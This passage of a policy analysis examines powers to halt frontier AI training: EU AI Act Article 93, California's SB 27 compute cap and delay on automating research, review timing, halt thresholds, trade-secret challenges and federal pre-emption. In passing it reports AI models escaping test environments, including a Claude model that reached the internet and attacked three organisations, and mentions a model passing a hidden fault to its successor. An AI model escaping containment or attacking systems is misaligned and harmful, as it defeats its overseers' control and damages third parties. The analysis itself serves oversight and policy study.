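Under Article 93, the Commission's clearest power is to delay or limit a model's release. The article does not mention halting a training run. The Commission could argue that a pause counts as a way to reduce risk, but it would first need to evaluate a model that may not be finished. Restricting a model's sale or withdrawing it from the market has little effect if the developer uses it only internally.

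The procedure also takes time. The Act's introductory text, available on Springlex, gives developers the procedural rights in the EU's general rules on product inspections. Those rules normally give a company at least ten working days to respond before a measure takes effect, which is a quarter of the example model's pre-training time. Authorities can skip the response period in an emergency.

Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* summarises further rules, in force since 10 August, on evaluations and on proceedings that may end in a fine. They cover access to the model, the choice of experts, and the developer's right to see the file and comment on preliminary findings. LexisNexis' *Commission consults on EU AI Act implementing regulation for evaluations and proceedings* reports that the draft also included interim measures in urgent cases, but the institute's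 summary of the final rules does not mention them.

By 6 December 2026 the Commission had not announced any measure under Article 93. Its most advanced cases concern the Hugging Face break-in and a similar incident at Anthropic, whose Claude model reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had supplied documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests for information. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission said it was still assessing the replies, while Bloomberg's sources expected formal investigations to open in December or January.

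Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents, because it exempts research and both happened during tests. Bloomberg's sources said the Commission might instead treat them as a failure to assess the risks of internal research. If that approach fails, the EU will have little power over the stage of development where the most serious known incidents have happened.

Staffing is another constraint. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain, which recommends having at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

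### California's proposal to slow AI research

The powers described so far depend on somebody finding a fault. California's SB 27, which Senator Josh Becker introduced on 7 December 2026, would restrict the largest developers whether or not an auditor had found one. *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) explains the bill's two main mechanisms, both of which would start on 1 April 2027.

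The first is a cap on the share of a company's computing power that it may spend on frontier AI research and development, including training, experiments and running AI agents. The other is a delay before a developer could use a model to automate frontier AI research, which would run for a set period after the developer last changes the model's parameters. During the delay, the developer could still train the model further, test it, sell access to it and use it for safety work. The bill leaves both the percentage and the length of the delay blank.

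These limits would apply to companies that spent more than $1 billion on frontier research and development in the past 12 months and have trained at least one model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. From July 2027, the California Office of Emergency Services could also limit the pace of progress in other ways or set a minimum share of computing that companies must devote to safety. A violation could cost $1 million a day or a percentage of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, though that percentage is also still blank.

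Supporters think competition stops companies from slowing down on their own. White reports that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher who spoke at the bill's launch, said developers largely neglect basic safety practices because none will risk falling behind. A rule that binds all the large developers would reduce that pressure. Lifland and colleagues estimate, "quite optimistically", that it could provide about a year for safety research and for national or international agreements. They advised the Secure AI Project, one of the bill's sponsors, so they are not neutral. Mowshowitz also endorses the bill, but would not have a year ago, for fear that the state would implement it badly or too aggressively.

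Lifland and colleagues also raise some of the best objections. Their main worry is that the limits exempt models trained with less than 10²⁵ FLOP. A developer could train a model just below that threshold for about $11 million, at the prices used for the example model, and let it do the research. Because training methods keep improving, the small new model might be better than the large older one that the delay would allow. They recommend removing or revising the exemption.

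Companies could also choose how to measure their own computing. Independent checks of the figures would not start until October 2028, 18 months after the cap, and the state would have no power to audit them until then. Developers might pass research to start-ups that the limits don't cover, then benefit from the results.

Another weakness of capping the share of chips used for research is that the number allowed grows with the company's fleet. Suppose a company uses 70,000 of its 100,000 chips for research and the state sets the cap at 50 per cent. The company must move 20,000 chips to other work, but if it later doubles its fleet, it can use 100,000 chips for research, more than before the law. Mowshowitz reports that a pseudonymous OpenAI employee, Roon, has mixed feelings about the bill because of such proportional caps.

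The cap also treats careful and careless developers alike, and a state law does little to slow competitors abroad. Supporters can answer that nobody can yet tell reliably which developers are careful enough, but that makes the cap a precaution rather than a response to evidence. The delay is easier to defend because it would give an auditor a fixed period to examine a finished model before the model started work on its successor and could pass on a hidden fault.

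The April start date is ambitious because California bills normally take effect the following January. To meet it, the legislature would have to pass SB 27 as an urgent measure, with two-thirds of the votes in each house. The same package includes proposals for emergency shutdown plans and a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI, according to KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026). If legislators wanted only the power to stop a dangerous training run, AB 1's emergency orders would be better targeted.

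### Reports that arrive after the run

Whatever powers a regulator has, it needs evidence early enough to intervene. OpenAI acknowledged the Hugging Face break-in on 21 July 2026, and the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies 138 days later, long enough for a developer to pre-train the example model twice.

Regular reviews can miss a training run. If a run lasts *d* days and reviews take place every *T* days, the chance that no review falls during the run is (*T* − *d*)/*T*, or zero if the run lasts longer than *T* days.

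| Interval between reviews | Chance of missing a 56-day pre-training run | Chance of missing a reinforcement learning stage of 4.7 days, like the K2 Team's |
|---|---|---|
| 91 days | 38% | 95% |
| 30 days | 0% | 84% |
| 7 days | 0% | 33% |
| 1 day | 0% | 0% |

The real delay is longer because a report describes what has already happened. A quarterly summary that a developer sends to California under SB 53 might describe a grader the developer stopped using ten weeks earlier. SB 27's monthly reports would be better for following trends in computing but would still come too late to stop a short stage of training.

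Regulators can avoid some of this by linking reviews to events instead of dates, such as the start of a new training stage or the model's first internal use. The regulator and the developer can then prepare for each review, and the developer can schedule other work for the chips. But a fault that appears the day after a review can persist until the next one.

Continuous review finds faults sooner but raises more false alarms. Suppose each check has a 1 per cent chance of raising a false alarm, independent of the other checks. Four fixed reviews would produce at least one false alarm in about 4 per cent of runs, and daily checks over 56 days would produce at least one in 43 per cent. If every alarm stopped the run for a week, developers would soon press for less sensitive checks.

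### Wrongful halts and missed ones

A simple rule is to halt a run when

*p* × *L* > *C*,

where *p* is the chance that the halt would prevent serious harm, *L* is the size of that harm and *C* is the cost of halting. For the example model, a week's halt costs $3.4 million in idle chips. If the possible harm is $1 billion, the threshold for property damage in SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk, a halt is worthwhile whenever *p* exceeds about 0.34 per cent. If the possible harm is $10 million, *p* would have to exceed 34 per cent.

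This calculation leaves out the harm of falling behind a competitor, which may matter more to the company than the chips. It also requires an estimate of *p*, which nobody can make precisely for a new kind of fault. Ziosi and colleagues describe the broader dilemma for governments, which may entrench ineffective policies if they act too early and may leave society exposed if they wait.

Wrongly halting a training run is a less serious mistake than failing to halt a dangerous one. Engineers can resume a halted run from the last checkpoint, so the developer loses time and money but no work. If a regulator fails to halt a dangerous run, the model may already have broken into another company's systems by the time anyone acts. A regulator should therefore accept weaker evidence for a short pause than for a long one, and demand much stronger evidence before ordering a model's deletion, which the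 developer can't reverse.

The best arrangement combines the two kinds of review. Software would monitor the run continuously and automatically stop the affected work after certain events, such as a model reaching the internet from a closed test. Staff would then have perhaps 24 hours to investigate, at a cost of up to $480,000 for the example run. Only a regulator could extend the halt against the developer's wishes, and it would have to give reasons. Such a rule would have stopped OpenAI's evaluation after the alert on 27 June.

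### Trade secrets and compelled speech

A developer that objects to an order or a disclosure duty can go to court. xAI, the developer of Grok, brought the most direct American test so far when it challenged AB 2013, California's law on training data documentation.

xAI argues that its choice of datasets is a trade secret and that forcing it to publish this information takes its property without compensation. It also argues that the law violates the First Amendment by compelling it to speak, and is too vague about how much detail a company must give. California replies that the law asks only for a high-level summary of facts that help consumers, which a company can provide without revealing how it selects or combines its data. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law, finding that xAI had not shown it was likely to win. That was a preliminary decision, so it does not settle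 whether the law is constitutional.

Older cases support both sides. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the US Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property, but that a pesticide maker had no claim over data it submitted knowing that the law allowed the government to disclose them. If the government had promised secrecy, it might have to compensate the company for disclosing the data. In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law under which the state could have published the ingredients of each brand of cigarettes.

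Under free-speech law, courts give governments more room to require factual, uncontroversial information about a product than to require opinions. In 2024 another appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined categories such as hate speech. SB 27's requirement for monthly computing figures should be fairly easy to defend because they are factual. Its requirement to publish employee surveys, including staff views on how much AI speeds up their work, may be harder to defend.

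These disputes mainly concern publication. Showing records to an inspector in confidence threatens a trade secret far less than publishing them, and the public can benefit from an inspection without knowing the exact data mix. But if everything stayed secret, outsiders could not tell whether the regulator had ignored a serious finding. A reasonable compromise is to give inspectors the full records and publish their conclusions, with reasons for any redactions.

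### Federal pre-emption

Congress could remove many of the state powers. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. It would override state laws on model development for three years and create a federal framework, Newsweek reports. Neither chamber can act on the draft until a member introduces it, and the next Congress begins on 3 January 2027.

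Supporters of pre-emption argue that developers train models for the whole country, often in several states at once, and can't sensibly follow 50 sets of rules for a single run. Conflicting state thresholds would cost small companies more than large ones. A federal agency could also hire scarce experts once, instead of competing for them with California, New York and Illinois.

Opponents reply that states have acted because Congress has not, and that three years is a long time in AI. If the draft became law on 1 July 2027, it would override state rules until July 2030. SB 27's cap, if the legislature passed it on time, would have been in force for three months by then, and the independent checks due in October 2028 would not begin on schedule. A federal framework with inspections and a power to halt dangerous runs would be better than a collection of state laws, but one that only required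 companies to publish their own plans would leave a gap in oversight.

The draft's ban also covers only state laws written specifically for model development, so general laws on privacy, fraud and consumer protection would probably remain in force. State attorneys general could still sue over misused data or a damaging escape, but usually only after the harm had happened.

Until Congress acts, the states' laws remain in force unless a court blocks them. President Trump's executive order against state AI laws can't repeal them. To block a law, the federal government would have to persuade a judge that it conflicts with an existing federal statute or with the Constitution, for example by placing an excessive burden on trade between states. California could answer that in 2023 the Supreme Court upheld its rules on pork from other states. But those rules applied to meat sold in California, so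 a California cap on research carried out in a Texas data centre would be harder to defend.
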